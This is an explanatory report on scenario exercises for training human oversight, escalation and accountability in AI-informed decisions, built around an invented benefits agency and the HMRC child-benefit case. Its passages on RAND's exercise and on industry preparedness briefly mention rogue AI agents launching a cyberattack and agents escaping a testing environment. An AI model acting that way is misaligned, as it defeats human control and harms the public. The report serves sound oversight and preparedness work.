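# Scenario Exercises for Training Human Oversight, Escalation and Responsibility in AI-Informed Decisions

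## What these exercises are and the problem they address

A scenario exercise is a planned session in which people work through an invented but realistic situation and make, or at least discuss, the decisions it would require. The exercises described here deal with *AI-informed decisions*, which rely on an AI system's output and for which a person or group is answerable. A bank officer makes one when she refuses a loan because a model has scored the applicant as a bad risk. The exercises aim to find out who would overrule the system if it were wrong, when someone senior would hear about a doubt, and who would answer for the result.

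This report uses an invented benefits agency as its example throughout. The agency uses a model that searches payment records for signs of fraud and recommends 1,200 payment suspensions a day. Caseworkers accept or reject each recommendation. A duty manager, a director of operations and a chief executive rank above them. The agency's written policy, which nobody has ever tried out, requires a human to review every recommendation and staff to raise serious concerns with management.

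A caseworker and her three superiors sit down with a facilitator, who runs the session. The facilitator reads out the opening situation: a surprising number of the people on today's list live in the same two postcodes. The caseworker says she would mention this to the duty manager. The facilitator then hands over a card. In the scenario, the duty manager is now on a train with no signal, and the suspensions take effect at noon. The caseworker supposes that the director could stop them, but the director had always thought that was the duty manager's job. The chief executive asks who approved the model. After ten minutes of discussion, the facilitator reads out the next card.

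### Where the method comes from

The session at the invented agency is a *tabletop exercise*, a guided discussion in which participants say what they would do as a scenario unfolds. Each card is an *inject*, new information that participants receive at a planned moment. Facilitators typically allow five to ten minutes of discussion between prompts, according to *Facilitating a Tabletop Incident Response Exercise* (2025), a guide from CoSN, an American association of school technology staff. They sometimes learn most by keeping quiet. After the exercise, the group holds a *debrief*, a structured review of what happened and why.

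These exercises descend most directly from emergency management. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), covers formats ranging from games, in which the players' choices have consequences, to drills and full-scale exercises, in which staff actually make the calls and mobilise people and equipment. Computer-security specialists use tabletop exercises to rehearse cyberattacks and system failures. In a tabletop, participants meet to validate the content of a plan by discussing what each of them would do in an emergency, according to the definition that Ayala (2016) reprints from a guide to exercising IT plans by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). TechTarget's *What is a tabletop exercise (TTX)?* dates the NIST guide to 2006 and international guidelines for exercises in general to 2013.

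Wargaming contributed an opponent, so that when a player moves, an umpire or the other side responds. The connection survives in job titles. The people Hurley interviewed for a report on tabletop exercises in the trade publication IT Brew included the "director of global wargaming and exercise practice" at the technology company Booz Allen. Flight simulation added practice on the machine itself. A pilot in a simulator handles an engine failure using the instruments in front of her while an instructor watches, rather than describing what she would do.

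That last difference matters for AI. The *CTEP Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says a tabletop exercise takes place in an "informal, stress-free environment". In such a setting, almost anyone will say they would check a doubtful recommendation, but a discussion cannot show whether they would do so when hurrying to finish before lunch.

Organisers can at least pose that question by having people work on realistic output in a *decision lab*. The term has no settled meaning, but here it means a session in which participants make real-time choices with an AI system's output in front of them while observers record and score the choices. The organisers may hide a wrong output, called a *seeded error*, among the right ones to measure how many people catch it.

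### Oversight, authority and accountability

*Human oversight* means people monitoring an AI system in use, with the means to question, overrule or stop it. A caseworker at the invented agency oversees the model when she checks its recommendation against the claimant's file and can reject it. The EU's AI Act requires oversight for high-risk systems, but putting a person at a screen may satisfy a legal requirement without preventing any harm.

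Researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week on this problem in the summer of 2025, at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues set out the results in the seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*. They define oversight by its aim, which is to reduce risk sufficiently, and they make its effectiveness depend on four properties of the overseer:

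- *Epistemic access*: she can find out what she needs to know. A caseworker who sees a name and a fraud score, but no file, lacks it.
- *Causal power*: she can change what happens. A "reject" button that only sends a comment to a mailbox does not give it to her.
- *Self-control*: she can act on her own judgement, which is harder at the end of a long shift.
- *Fitting intentions*: she is trying to prevent wrong suspensions and not merely to clear the queue.

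The account builds on the paper *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024). Its central claim, which two of the paper's contributors presented at the seminar, is that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. It follows that an organisation cannot create effective oversight just by appointing someone. If the caseworker could not have known that a suspension was wrong, or could not have stopped it, she was not morally responsible for it and so was not an effective overseer.

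Several of the seminar's participants have since developed its ideas into a framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The framework measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In the first, a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In the second, a human detects inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In the third, the human and the system together perform better than either would alone. The invented agency's caseworkers, who are asked to detect errors a combined 1,200 times a day, are an example of the second.

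The framework also covers people other than the system's direct user. A caseworker can correct a single output, but someone else has to monitor outputs across thousands of cases and retrain or withdraw the model, and a compliance officer may have to enforce the rules on both. Gaube and colleagues therefore count flagging a case and escalating a decision as interventions, along with correcting an output and halting the process. They also warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

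That warning is a reason to distinguish authority from accountability, which can easily lie with different people. *Authority* is the recognised power to accept, overrule, pause or restart. The duty manager at the invented agency has authority over the day's suspensions if the caseworkers and the IT staff would hold the suspensions when she told them to. *Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to others and bear the consequences. In a real case, Marks (2026), the chief executive of the UK tax authority, HMRC, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September 2026 about a benefits check that had gone wrong.

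*Escalation* means passing a decision to someone with more authority, and it connects the levels. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The caseworker overrides the model when she rejects one suspension. If she reports the two postcodes to the duty manager, she escalates, and only that report can help the people on her colleagues' lists.

*Automation bias* may keep her from doing either. This is the tendency, studied in psychology experiments, to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. A caseworker shows it when she stops opening files because the model is usually right. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is a failure to notice a problem because the system raised no alarm. For example, a claimant's letter says that she has moved abroad, but the caseworker misses it because the model does not flag her, and the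 agency keeps paying. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation, as when a caseworker suspends a man's payment because the model has confused him with his father, even though the father's different date of birth is in the file.

### What a written policy leaves untested

An organisation can put all of this into a policy and still not know how its people would behave. The UK government's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* says that a plan cannot be considered reliable until an exercise has shown that it works. Older UK government advice to emergency responders warns against false confidence in a written plan. Schrills, Kahr and colleagues (2026) see a similar danger in badly implemented AI oversight, which leads people to believe that someone is watching the system when nobody is.

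AI policies are more common than tested processes for overriding AI systems. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, 38 per cent of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12 per cent of respondents worked somewhere with a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Another 39 per cent did not know whether they had a documented process, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). These figures reflect respondents' beliefs about their own employers, and ISACA sells courses and credentials in the subject. Still, the respondents work in audit, security and governance, and if they do not know whether a process exists, a caseworker is unlikely to know either.

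A policy that names who may stop a system is no help if nobody can reach that person. One consultant whom Hurley interviewed tests energy companies on this in exercises by telling them that the chief information officer is stuck in an elevator. When ISACA (2026) asked how quickly respondents could halt an AI system in a security incident, 56 per cent did not know and 32 per cent thought they could do it within an hour. At the invented agency, the system makes another 1,200 recommendations each day that staff spend looking for the right person.

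Staff also have to recognise when to escalate, and events at HMRC in 2025 show how hard that can be. The case closely resembles the invented agency, except that HMRC used data matching instead of an AI model and its staff made each suspension by hand. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, investigated the case in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC compared child benefit claims with travel records to find parents who had left the country. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped claimants who evidently still worked in the UK. For the wider rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. By October 2025 it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, about as many as the invented agency's model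 would recommend suspending in twenty days. HMRC later confirmed that 59 per cent of them were eligible.

HMRC had some warning from its phone lines. In the week of 15 September it handled calls equal to 4 per cent of its open enquiries, and two weeks later the figure was 13 per cent. Around the middle of October, HMRC realised it needed to act. It opened another 9,839 enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October, more than in any other fortnight, and stopped opening them only at the end of the month. The warning is much clearer in hindsight. The ratio had already reached 10 per cent in August, when fewer than a thousand enquiries were open, HMRC had expected more calls as it scaled up, and complaints about child benefit as a whole had not risen. Staff were counting the calls, but they had no target for claimants' experience against which to judge whether the number was too high.

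Another problem is who accepts responsibility for the outcome. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the payroll check at a workshop in May 2025, and HMRC told the National Audit Office that they had felt empowered to do so. Internal auditors later found that the project had no Senior Responsible Owner, the British civil service's term for the one named person who answers for a piece of work. A cross-government board had approved the use of the travel data, but HMRC regarded the change as an internal matter and did not report it. The board said that it would expect to hear of major changes between a pilot and a rollout. Each position is reasonable on its own, but together they meant that nobody with the standing to object considered the change, and the chief executive eventually had to explain it.

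Adding more overseers does not necessarily solve this. When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in a hiring process, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that each would leave responsibility to the other. ISACA's respondents disagreed about who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm: 28 per cent said the board or executives, 18 per cent the head of IT or technology and 13 per cent the head of information security, while 20 per cent did not know. Tintarev's *Black Mirror Writers' Room Exercise* records television plots invented by researchers at Dagstuhl. In one, a transport official looks for the cause of chaos on the network and finds a series of decisions by an AI tool that he had authorised himself.

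HMRC had also run a pilot for most of 2024, and it had gone well. Much of the trouble came from changes staff made afterwards that HMRC never piloted.

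## Choosing the purpose, the format and the participants

Exercises miss things, as HMRC's pilot did, and what they miss depends on what participants do in the session. Organisers therefore need to decide what an exercise is for before they choose a format or invite anyone.

### Settling on one main purpose

UK government guidance on business continuity gives three main purposes for an exercise: validating existing arrangements and finding ways to improve them, training staff in their roles, and testing whether procedures and systems work. For AI-informed decisions, these amount to finding gaps, practising a skill and testing a procedure. The invented benefits agency has reason to want all three.

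Its managers do not know who could stop the suspensions if the duty manager were out of reach. To find gaps like this, they need people from several levels to describe what they would do and to admit when they don't know. Nobody passes or fails the session, which produces a list of things to fix.

To get better at spotting wrong recommendations, a caseworker has to work through many of them and find out which ones she misjudged. An hour's conversation about one alarming case gives her very little of that practice.

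To test a procedure, the agency needs a procedure and a standard to judge it by. *PD 25666* (BSI, 2010), a British guide to exercising, defines testing as a type of exercise with an expectation of pass or fail. Suppose the agency decides that the duty manager must be able to hold all suspensions within thirty minutes of a caseworker's report. The organisers can then have a caseworker make the report and time how long the IT staff take to hold the suspensions in a copy of the system. Without the thirty-minute limit, the agency's managers would end up arguing about whether fifty minutes was fast enough.

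An exercise can look for gaps in procedures, train staff or test them, but these purposes interfere with each other in a single session. A caseworker who expects a score has good reason not to mention the files she no longer opens, though managers looking for gaps need to know about them. If a trainer stops to explain an error she missed, the explanation helps her with the next case, so the number of errors she catches no longer measures how well she works unaided. A test may well reveal a gap by accident, but there is no point in testing a shutdown procedure that nobody has written, so an organisation that has never exercised these decisions should normally start by looking for gaps.

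### Comparing the formats

Besides the tabletop exercise and the decision lab, organisers can run a *multi-team wargame*, in which separate teams respond to each other's moves, or a *reflective ethics exercise*, in which participants consider a system's risks and the values at stake, then agree on recommendations.

| Format | Cost | Realism | What organisers can measure | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
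| Tabletop exercise | Low: a room, a facilitator and a script | Realistic situation, but participants only describe their actions | Gaps and disagreements about roles, rules and contacts | Whether people would do what they say |
| Decision lab | Medium to high: case files, a working screen, prepared AI outputs, observers | Close to daily work for the person at the screen | Errors caught, time taken, overrides, escalations | Decisions by anyone outside the session, and behaviour when nobody is watching |
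| Multi-team wargame | High: several teams, umpires and rules | Realistic delays and conflicts between groups, with simplified individual tasks | Moves, messages, and who knew what at which point | How carefully individuals check outputs |
| Reflective ethics exercise | Low: a moderator and worksheets | Real or invented system, but no live decision | The risks and recommendations that people raise, and how far they agree | Speed, accuracy and the use of authority |

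Even a tabletop exercise can take some time to prepare. The annexes to the Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice* (2024) describe this format as needing relatively little preparation, but their sample timetable covers eight weeks, from a planning conference on 20 March, through four working-group meetings and a final conference, to the exercise itself on 15 May.

Older UK government guidance credits tabletop exercises with high levels of realism, which is fair for the situation but not for the caseworker's task. A good facilitator can make the chief executive feel the embarrassment of 1,200 wrong letters. But the caseworker has no file to open and no queue of other cases waiting, and the facilitator has more or less announced that something is wrong with the model.

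A decision lab gives a caseworker the file and the queue. It most resembles the live play exercise in the Cabinet Office annexes, which tests people in real time, with their usual techniques and equipment, and often against performance indicators. A lab can be small. The agency might give eight caseworkers forty prepared cases each, four of them with a wrong recommendation, which would create 32 chances to see whether someone catches an error. The main weakness is that the caseworkers know they are in an exercise. The lab also covers only what they do on screen, unless the organisers provide a duty manager they can phone.

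Wargames are better suited to problems between groups. NACCHO, an association of American local health departments, defines a game as a simulation of operations that often involves two or more teams, usually in competition, with rules and data that depict a real-life situation. The teams need not be enemies. If HMRC's operations staff and the cross-government board had sat at one table to discuss moving the payroll check, the board would have heard about the move immediately. An exercise that puts the two groups in separate rooms and passes on only the messages they choose to send could reveal that nobody thinks to tell the board.

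All this takes people, although a language model can play some of the outside parties. Umpires also have to decide what follows from each move, or follow a script. FEMA considers identifying the critical decision points a major factor in evaluating a game successfully, since observers who do not know which choices matter will struggle to record them. Exercises involving many organisations can be very large. CISA (2022) brought together more than 2,000 participants from about 200 organisations for Cyber Storm VIII, a three-day simulation of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

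The name of a format is not a reliable guide to how an exercise runs. Interspill's *Crisis Exercises*, a paper from the oil-spill industry, compares the terms that different guidance bodies use and finds that they only broadly agree. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses both "game" and "tabletop exercise" for sessions in which a single group of ten to sixteen people plays the US president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, the players face a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. In the second, about a week later in the scenario, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it. The session takes two hours and the players do not have to prepare.

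Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times with different people, while notetakers recorded the discussions. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent, and they wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems before such a crisis began. Repeating a scenario with different people is an easy way to find out whether a problem is specific to one group. The benefits agency could run a scenario with four different duty managers.

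### Tabletop exercises about AI

A team with no experience of exercises can use the National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) almost as it comes. The centre, an Australian government body, released this facilitator guide in January with three scenarios, whose concepts it developed with the help of AI:

- A customer-service chatbot called Sam makes a business more efficient but starts giving customers misleading information.
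- A recruitment tool screens applicants in a way that raises concerns about fairness, transparency and discrimination.
- A team uses generative AI to draft a grant application, which turns out to contain inaccurate citations and claims.

The exercise is for three to five people, including a facilitator, who doesn't need to be senior or have technical knowledge. Participants read the centre's guidance on AI practices in advance but first see the scenario on the day. The hour begins with a ten-minute introduction and briefing, followed by ten minutes of initial discussion. The facilitator then spends thirty minutes introducing injects, one at a time, to increase the pressure. In the last ten minutes, the group agrees on what to do next. The centre suggests recording up to three priority issues and one to three actions that the organisation could realistically make progress on within a few months.

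The facilitator opens with a no-blame rule, explaining that the group is there to find weaknesses in systems and processes, not to fault individuals. The facilitator still challenges vague answers. If someone says "We would check the policy", the National AI Centre wants the facilitator to ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. At the benefits agency, these questions would quickly show that the rule about raising "serious concerns with management" doesn't specify a manager.

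The guide also tells facilitators to steer the group away from how the AI works and back to governance. That keeps non-specialists in the conversation, but nobody learns whether a caseworker could have recognised the wrong output. The limit of five people is also awkward for the agency, because the caseworker, her three superiors and the facilitator fill every place, leaving nobody from IT to explain how long it takes to stop the model. The guide contains no results from organisations that have used it, so readers can judge it only by how plausible the design seems.

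Boards of directors need a different session, because they seldom see individual outputs. Brown (2026) discusses one in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, written for the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD). Brown, a security adviser at Microsoft who sits on several corporate boards, argues that directors wrongly expect AI incidents to resemble cyberattacks and may therefore rehearse the wrong thing. In his view, people will ask why the board allowed the system to act as it did, rather than how quickly the board responded.

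The article's public summary, which an AI system generated and NACD's editors reviewed, recommends that an AI tabletop test the triggers for escalation, decision-making in the responsible committee, and whether the documentation is ready. It particularly emphasizes ambiguous failures. At the benefits agency, an outage would reach the chief executive within the hour, but a slow rise in successful appeals might not reach the board for months. A board exercise could start with that rise and have each director say when they would have expected to hear of it and which committee would have taken it up. The Australian exercise is also open to board members, but a board that used it unchanged might spend its hour on the chatbot's errors and never discuss how the board would learn of them.

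Two years earlier, on 13 June 2024, CISA had run a larger AI tabletop exercise, the US federal government's first with private companies on responding to AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. They came from government agencies and from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir. CyberScoop counted 15 companies, as well as several foreign cyber-defence agencies.

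CISA did not disclose the incident it simulated, which is standard practice according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency work out whom to contact in the private sector when something goes wrong, and had done the same for the companies. It also helped CISA develop a playbook on sharing information about AI incidents, which the agency later published. These results are useful for cooperation between organisations under attack, which is a different problem from a caseworker's decision about whether to trust a fraud score.

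AI companies also hold their own exercises, but little about them is public. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through scenarios for the political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. The article, which the news site Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), mentions AI agents escaping from a company's testing environment and people misusing available models as possible causes of a catastrophe. Most of the planning, however, concerns how to educate members of Congress before they legislate.

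An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that teams at the company discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and said the company does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* and Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* both relied on the Axios report, so they do not confirm it independently. OpenAI's statement leaves out who takes part, whether anyone practises stopping a model, and what the company has changed as a result of the exercises, so other organisations would struggle to copy them.

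### Exercises in moral judgement

In a tabletop exercise, participants respond to a scenario in which something has gone wrong. Organisations also have to decide what would count as going wrong, preferably before they start using the system. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, propose exercises for practising this judgement. They borrow from early monastic communities, whose members made decisions together by listening closely to each other and to their own thoughts.

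A *moral exercise* has three steps. First, the moderators describe a concrete AI application and encourage participants to rely more on their professional experience and judgement than on technical skill.

Next, participants explore the problem alone. Each writes down possible risks, picks the one that seems most critical, and then does the same with recommendations. Worksheets leave only a small space for each answer. Participants then sit in a circle and take turns reading out what they wrote, without explaining it. The others record it as faithfully as they can and may not comment. Each person then chooses someone else's recommendation and reads it aloud.

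Finally, participants review the recommendations, looking for those that came up often and for isolated ones that deserve attention. Each small group puts forward the two with the most agreement and writes a third, perhaps by combining several ideas. The moderators then rank the recommendations by counting the overlaps between the groups' lists.

Crafa and Scantamburlo tested this in three pilots between June and December 2024. The first was at a digital services company in Milan, where thirteen employees spent four hours on an AI assistant that their employer was developing to answer questions about its policies and projects. They worried that old versions of documents would produce wrong answers and that colleagues would talk to each other less. They strongly supported having a committee from several disciplines monitor the assistant's quality. The company used a report of the results to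 develop the assistant further.

These employees rated the exercise highly, with averages on a five-point scale of 4.8 for comfort, 4.8 for the usefulness of the activity and its recommendations, and 4.2 for how far it had stimulated ethical reflection. All fully agreed that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession. They also mentioned difficulties, such as having too little time for group work and having to choose only one topic. One participant had hoped for a franker conversation about how the company works, because ethical ways of doing things are "often at odds with the way we do business".

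The pilot with researchers was less personal. Twenty people at an AI ethics workshop in Germany considered a fictional university's AI tutor, but they had only ninety minutes and skipped the final step. Their worksheets contained many stock phrases, such as "human in the loop". Crafa and Scantamburlo suspect this was because the tutor had no direct bearing on the participants' lives. Some participants feared the process would lose minority views, and one thought simple issues needed a simpler method, such as adding up people's preferences. Four or five wanted to try the exercise in their own work.

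Fifteen students at a German university did the same shortened exercise in December, this time about a chatbot offering academic guidance and emotional support. They liked that everyone had a turn, but shy participants read too quickly or quietly, and some struggled to take notes. One student would have put sustainability first if working alone, but the group settled on shared concerns such as data privacy, which could be seen as finding common ground or as losing a good point.

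Crafa and Scantamburlo acknowledge that the exercise's effect on people is hard to measure. They do not know whether a shortened version works or whether there should be a minimum length, and they want to study how to train moderators. At the company, some participants felt that the reading round gave everyone an equal voice, while others were uneasy about having people of different rank in the group.

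The evidence only partly supports the enthusiasm. The reported scores come from thirteen people, who gave them right after a session that the researchers had moderated themselves. Nobody had to accept or reject an AI output, so we can't tell from the pilots whether participants became better overseers. The pilots do show that a group can produce a usable list of concerns in half a day, which would help the benefits agency if it were considering extending its model to disability payments and had not yet decided how many wrongful suspensions would be too many.

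### Choosing who takes part

The people who would make a decision in real life should make it in the exercise. RAND let its players interpret their roles without imitating any actual official, which makes sense for exploring national policy. But if the agency's director stands in for the duty manager, the organisers learn what the director thinks a duty manager should do. The actual duty manager should take part, and ideally so should the deputy who covers the night shift.

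Mixing ranks helps to find gaps, because a gap is often two people each believing that the other has the authority. But it can also silence junior participants, since few caseworkers will contradict the chief executive about how many files they open. Organisers can have participants write notes and read them out in turn, as in moral exercises, or they can hold a session for caseworkers first and share the answers with managers anonymously. Senior managers can stay away from practice sessions in a decision lab.

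Outsiders should take part when the decision depends on them. If a supplier runs the agency's model, only the supplier may know whether the agency can pause the suspensions without stopping all payments. Meeting beforehand may also be useful in itself. According to the older UK government guidance, people who already know each other respond much more effectively than people who meet for the first time in a disaster. That fits what Romans reported about contacts after the CISA exercise.

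New staff may need only a simple discussion at first. Ready Scotland's *Exercise guidance* recommends this format for introducing people to a new plan or role, and describes it as possibly the cheapest and quickest type of exercise. A caseworker who has never seen the policy on overrides should read and discuss it before being tested on it.

### A plan for the benefits agency

The agency should begin with the exercise in the top row of the table below, since it cannot sensibly test a way of stopping the model until it has agreed on one. It can choose from the other exercises according to what it needs to know. The lengths for the reflective exercise and the tabletop on stopping the model follow the published designs. The other lengths are reasonable starting points for an organisation of this kind.

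| Purpose at the invented agency | Format | Length | Who attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find gaps: who can stop the suspensions when the duty manager is away? | Tabletop exercise | 60 minutes | A caseworker, the duty manager, the director of operations, someone from IT, a facilitator |
| Find gaps: when would a slow rise in successful appeals reach the board? | Board-level tabletop exercise | 2 hours | Board members, the chief executive, the director of operations, a facilitator |
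| Find gaps: what could go wrong if the model also covered disability payments? | Reflective ethics exercise | Half a day | 12 to 15 people from casework, IT and policy, with claimants' representatives and an independent moderator |
| Find gaps: who would tell outside bodies about a change to the checks? | Multi-team wargame | 1 day | Separate teams for the agency, its software supplier and its oversight board, with umpires |
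| Practise a skill: checking recommendations against the file | Decision lab with feedback | Half a day, repeated | Groups of about eight caseworkers, a trainer, observers |
| Test a procedure: can staff hold all suspensions within thirty minutes of a report? | Decision lab with real phones and a copy of the payment system | 1 to 2 hours | The caseworker, duty manager and IT staff on shift, with observers keeping time |

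## Deciding who may overrule, who may stop the system and who answers

The last exercise in the agency's plan measures how long staff take to put all suspensions on hold after a caseworker reports a problem. The result would mean little if the duty manager had never agreed that holding them was her job.

Organisers therefore need a *decision-rights map*, a table stating who may accept, overrule, pause, restart and notify for each AI-informed decision. An organisational chart can't replace this map, although an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams tend to treat one as sufficient evidence of human oversight. The agency's chart shows that the duty manager reports to the director of operations, but not whether she may stop the model without asking him.

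### Drawing up the map

Each row of the map is a decision. The agency's staff make at least three kinds of decision involving its one model: whether to suspend a claimant's payment, whether to keep acting on the day's recommendations, and whether to change the model or the checks around it. Organisers easily forget the third kind, which HMRC got wrong when its staff moved the payroll check.

The columns for *accept* and *overrule* belong side by side because differences between them can affect decisions. If a caseworker can accept a recommendation with one click but needs a supervisor's signature to reject it, she will probably accept too many.

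Under *pause*, the organisers have to write down what stops. At the agency, a pause could mean that the model makes no new recommendations, that caseworkers stop accepting them, or that suspensions already accepted do not take effect. Only the last helps a claimant whose caseworker clicked "accept" an hour ago, and none restores payments to people who lost them last week.

*Restart* needs its own column because restarting too early has different consequences from pausing needlessly. A needless pause delays some fraud checks by a few hours, while a premature restart exposes another 1,200 people a day to a faulty model. It makes sense to let someone close to the work pause the model and to have someone more senior restart it after seeing evidence that the fault is gone. A manager who holds both powers may restart the model only because the queue is growing.

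*Notify outsiders* covers the supplier, the regulator, the oversight board and the claimants. The organisers should put one person's job title beside each recipient, or two managers may each assume the other has phoned.

A *deputy* takes over when the usual person is away. The deputy needs the same system permissions, since someone told to "cover for" the duty manager can't do so without her login rights. The *time limit* is how long someone has to act before the decision passes to the deputy or a default takes effect. For example, the agency might have IT staff hold the suspensions if no manager answers within thirty minutes. The escalation thresholds that start the time limit also need numerical values.

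Finally, *record* covers what people write down and who reads it. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report after an override may let a wrong output stand if they don't think they could justify rejecting it. The agency could avoid this by asking for a one-line reason whether the overseer accepts or overrides the output.

To fill in the map, the organisers can send a blank copy to everyone who might appear on it, have them complete it separately, and compare the answers. Any power that two people claim, or that nobody claims, is good material for a first tabletop exercise. A person's name should go into the final version only when she has agreed to it and the IT staff have confirmed that the system will let her use the power.

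### Two faults in the agency's map

The director of operations is accountable for the agency's use of the model. He approves this first draft:

| Decision | Accept | Overrule | Pause | Restart | Notify outsiders | Deputy | Time limit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one claimant's payment | Caseworker | Caseworker | Caseworker | Caseworker | Caseworker writes to the claimant | Another caseworker on shift | Before the suspension takes effect | Reason in the claimant's file |
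| Go on acting on the day's recommendations | Duty manager | Duty manager | Duty manager, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | Director of operations | Duty manager tells the supplier and the regulator | Night deputy, for staffing and single cases | 30 minutes from a caseworker's report | Incident log, read by IT |
| Change the model or the checks around it | Director of operations | Chief executive | Director of operations | Chief executive | Director of operations tells the oversight board | Chief executive | Five working days' notice | Minutes of the change meeting |

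Although the map has no empty cells, it gives nobody the right to pause suspensions overnight. Suppose a caseworker on the night shift notices at 11 p.m. that unusually many claimants live in the same two postcodes. The duty manager has gone home, and her right to pause ended at 6 p.m. The night deputy can move staff around and decide single cases but has no right to stop the rest. Suspensions that the night shift accepts take effect at 6 a.m., two hours before anyone with the right to pause them arrives.

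Nobody intended this. The managers who filled in the "pause" column were thinking of the duty manager's contract, and those who filled in the "deputy" column were thinking of sick leave. The agency could give the night deputy the right to pause, along with the login, or it could delay overnight suspensions until the duty manager starts work. The organisers can test either fix by having a caseworker phone in a report at 11 p.m.

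The other fault is that nobody tells the director about caseworkers' doubts. He will hear about a pause, because he has to approve the restart. But caseworkers' doubts go into the incident log, and the IT staff who read it are looking for technical faults. If reports of doubtful matches doubled in a month, IT would still see a system that was running normally. The director might first learn of the problem from a journalist, and he would have to explain it.

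He needs to receive the number of reports, rejections and successful appeals every week, and someone needs to notice if he doesn't reply. An exercise can check this by planting a rise in the log and counting the days until he mentions it.

### Finding out whether an overseer can oversee

Even a correct map only tells organisers who is supposed to act. The four conditions for effective oversight proposed by Sterz and colleagues help to find out whether that person could. Each can become a question that an exercise answers:

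| Condition | Question | How the agency could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | When the caseworker rejects a recommendation, does anything change for the claimant? | Have her reject one in a copy of the system, then check whether the payment goes out |
| Access to the relevant knowledge | Can she tell that the output is wrong, and does she know what she can do about it? | Seed an error that she could detect from the file, and ask her afterwards which actions she had considered |
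| Self-control | Can she still act on her own judgement when she is tired and the queue is long? | Seed errors late in a long session as well as early |
| Fitting intentions | What does she do when preventing a wrong suspension conflicts with another goal? | Set a daily target that she cannot meet if she opens every doubtful file |

In discussing causal power, Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options" from options that are real but unattractive. A broken stop button is a pseudo-option, and so is any control that the rest of the organisation ignores when someone uses it. Halting an entire production line is unattractive, but the person at the button can do it. Similarly, a caseworker who has to do twenty minutes of paperwork for a rejection still has causal power. Reducing the paperwork would help her, but a caseworker whose button is broken needs one that works. An exercise that only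 counted rejections would not show which problem a caseworker had.

The knowledge condition requires the overseer to know enough to reduce the risk, even if that knowledge is imperfect. The overseer has to know, among other things, which interventions exist and what they would do. A caseworker who spots the two postcodes but has never heard of the night deputy fails this condition.

Self-control is harder to test in an hour-long exercise. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An exercise is rarely that dull, and the presence of observers helps participants stay alert.

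An exercise can reveal even less about intentions, since everyone taking part wants to look conscientious. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to pick the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the AI system's rankings. She may be able to do one job only at the expense of the other. A caseworker with a daily target faces a similar conflict. If she stops opening files to meet it, observers learn more about the effect of the target than about her character.

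*Fitting intentions* may also depend on how people experience the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and psychological theories of work design, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions from overseeing badly. But it suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. The agency should therefore review its targets before replacing its caseworkers.

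Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much is enough in a given setting. An agency that wants to grade its overseers as pass or fail has to set that standard itself.

### When nobody is responsible, or the wrong person is

In Sterz and colleagues' account, moral responsibility depends on causal power, knowledge and self-control. This leads to a worrying argument about a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody is morally responsible.

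Suppose the model wrongly flags hundreds of people in the two postcodes. Its developers trained it on past cases and could not foresee this pattern. The caseworkers could reject each recommendation but could not see what was wrong with it. The director could have stopped the system but did not know anything was wrong. The model is not a moral agent, so we can't blame it either. Everyone involved lacked at least one of the conditions, so nobody seems responsible, although the claimants have lost their money because of choices people made.

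The argument is most convincing if we look only at the moment of the suspension. Weeks earlier, the director had approved a map under which warnings went to a log he never read. He had the power to change that, he could have seen the problem by following one warning through the table, and nobody was rushing him. He is therefore at least partly responsible for his later ignorance. Several people can share responsibility for the same risk under the account by Sterz and colleagues, so the developers may be responsible too if they knew the model matched addresses badly.

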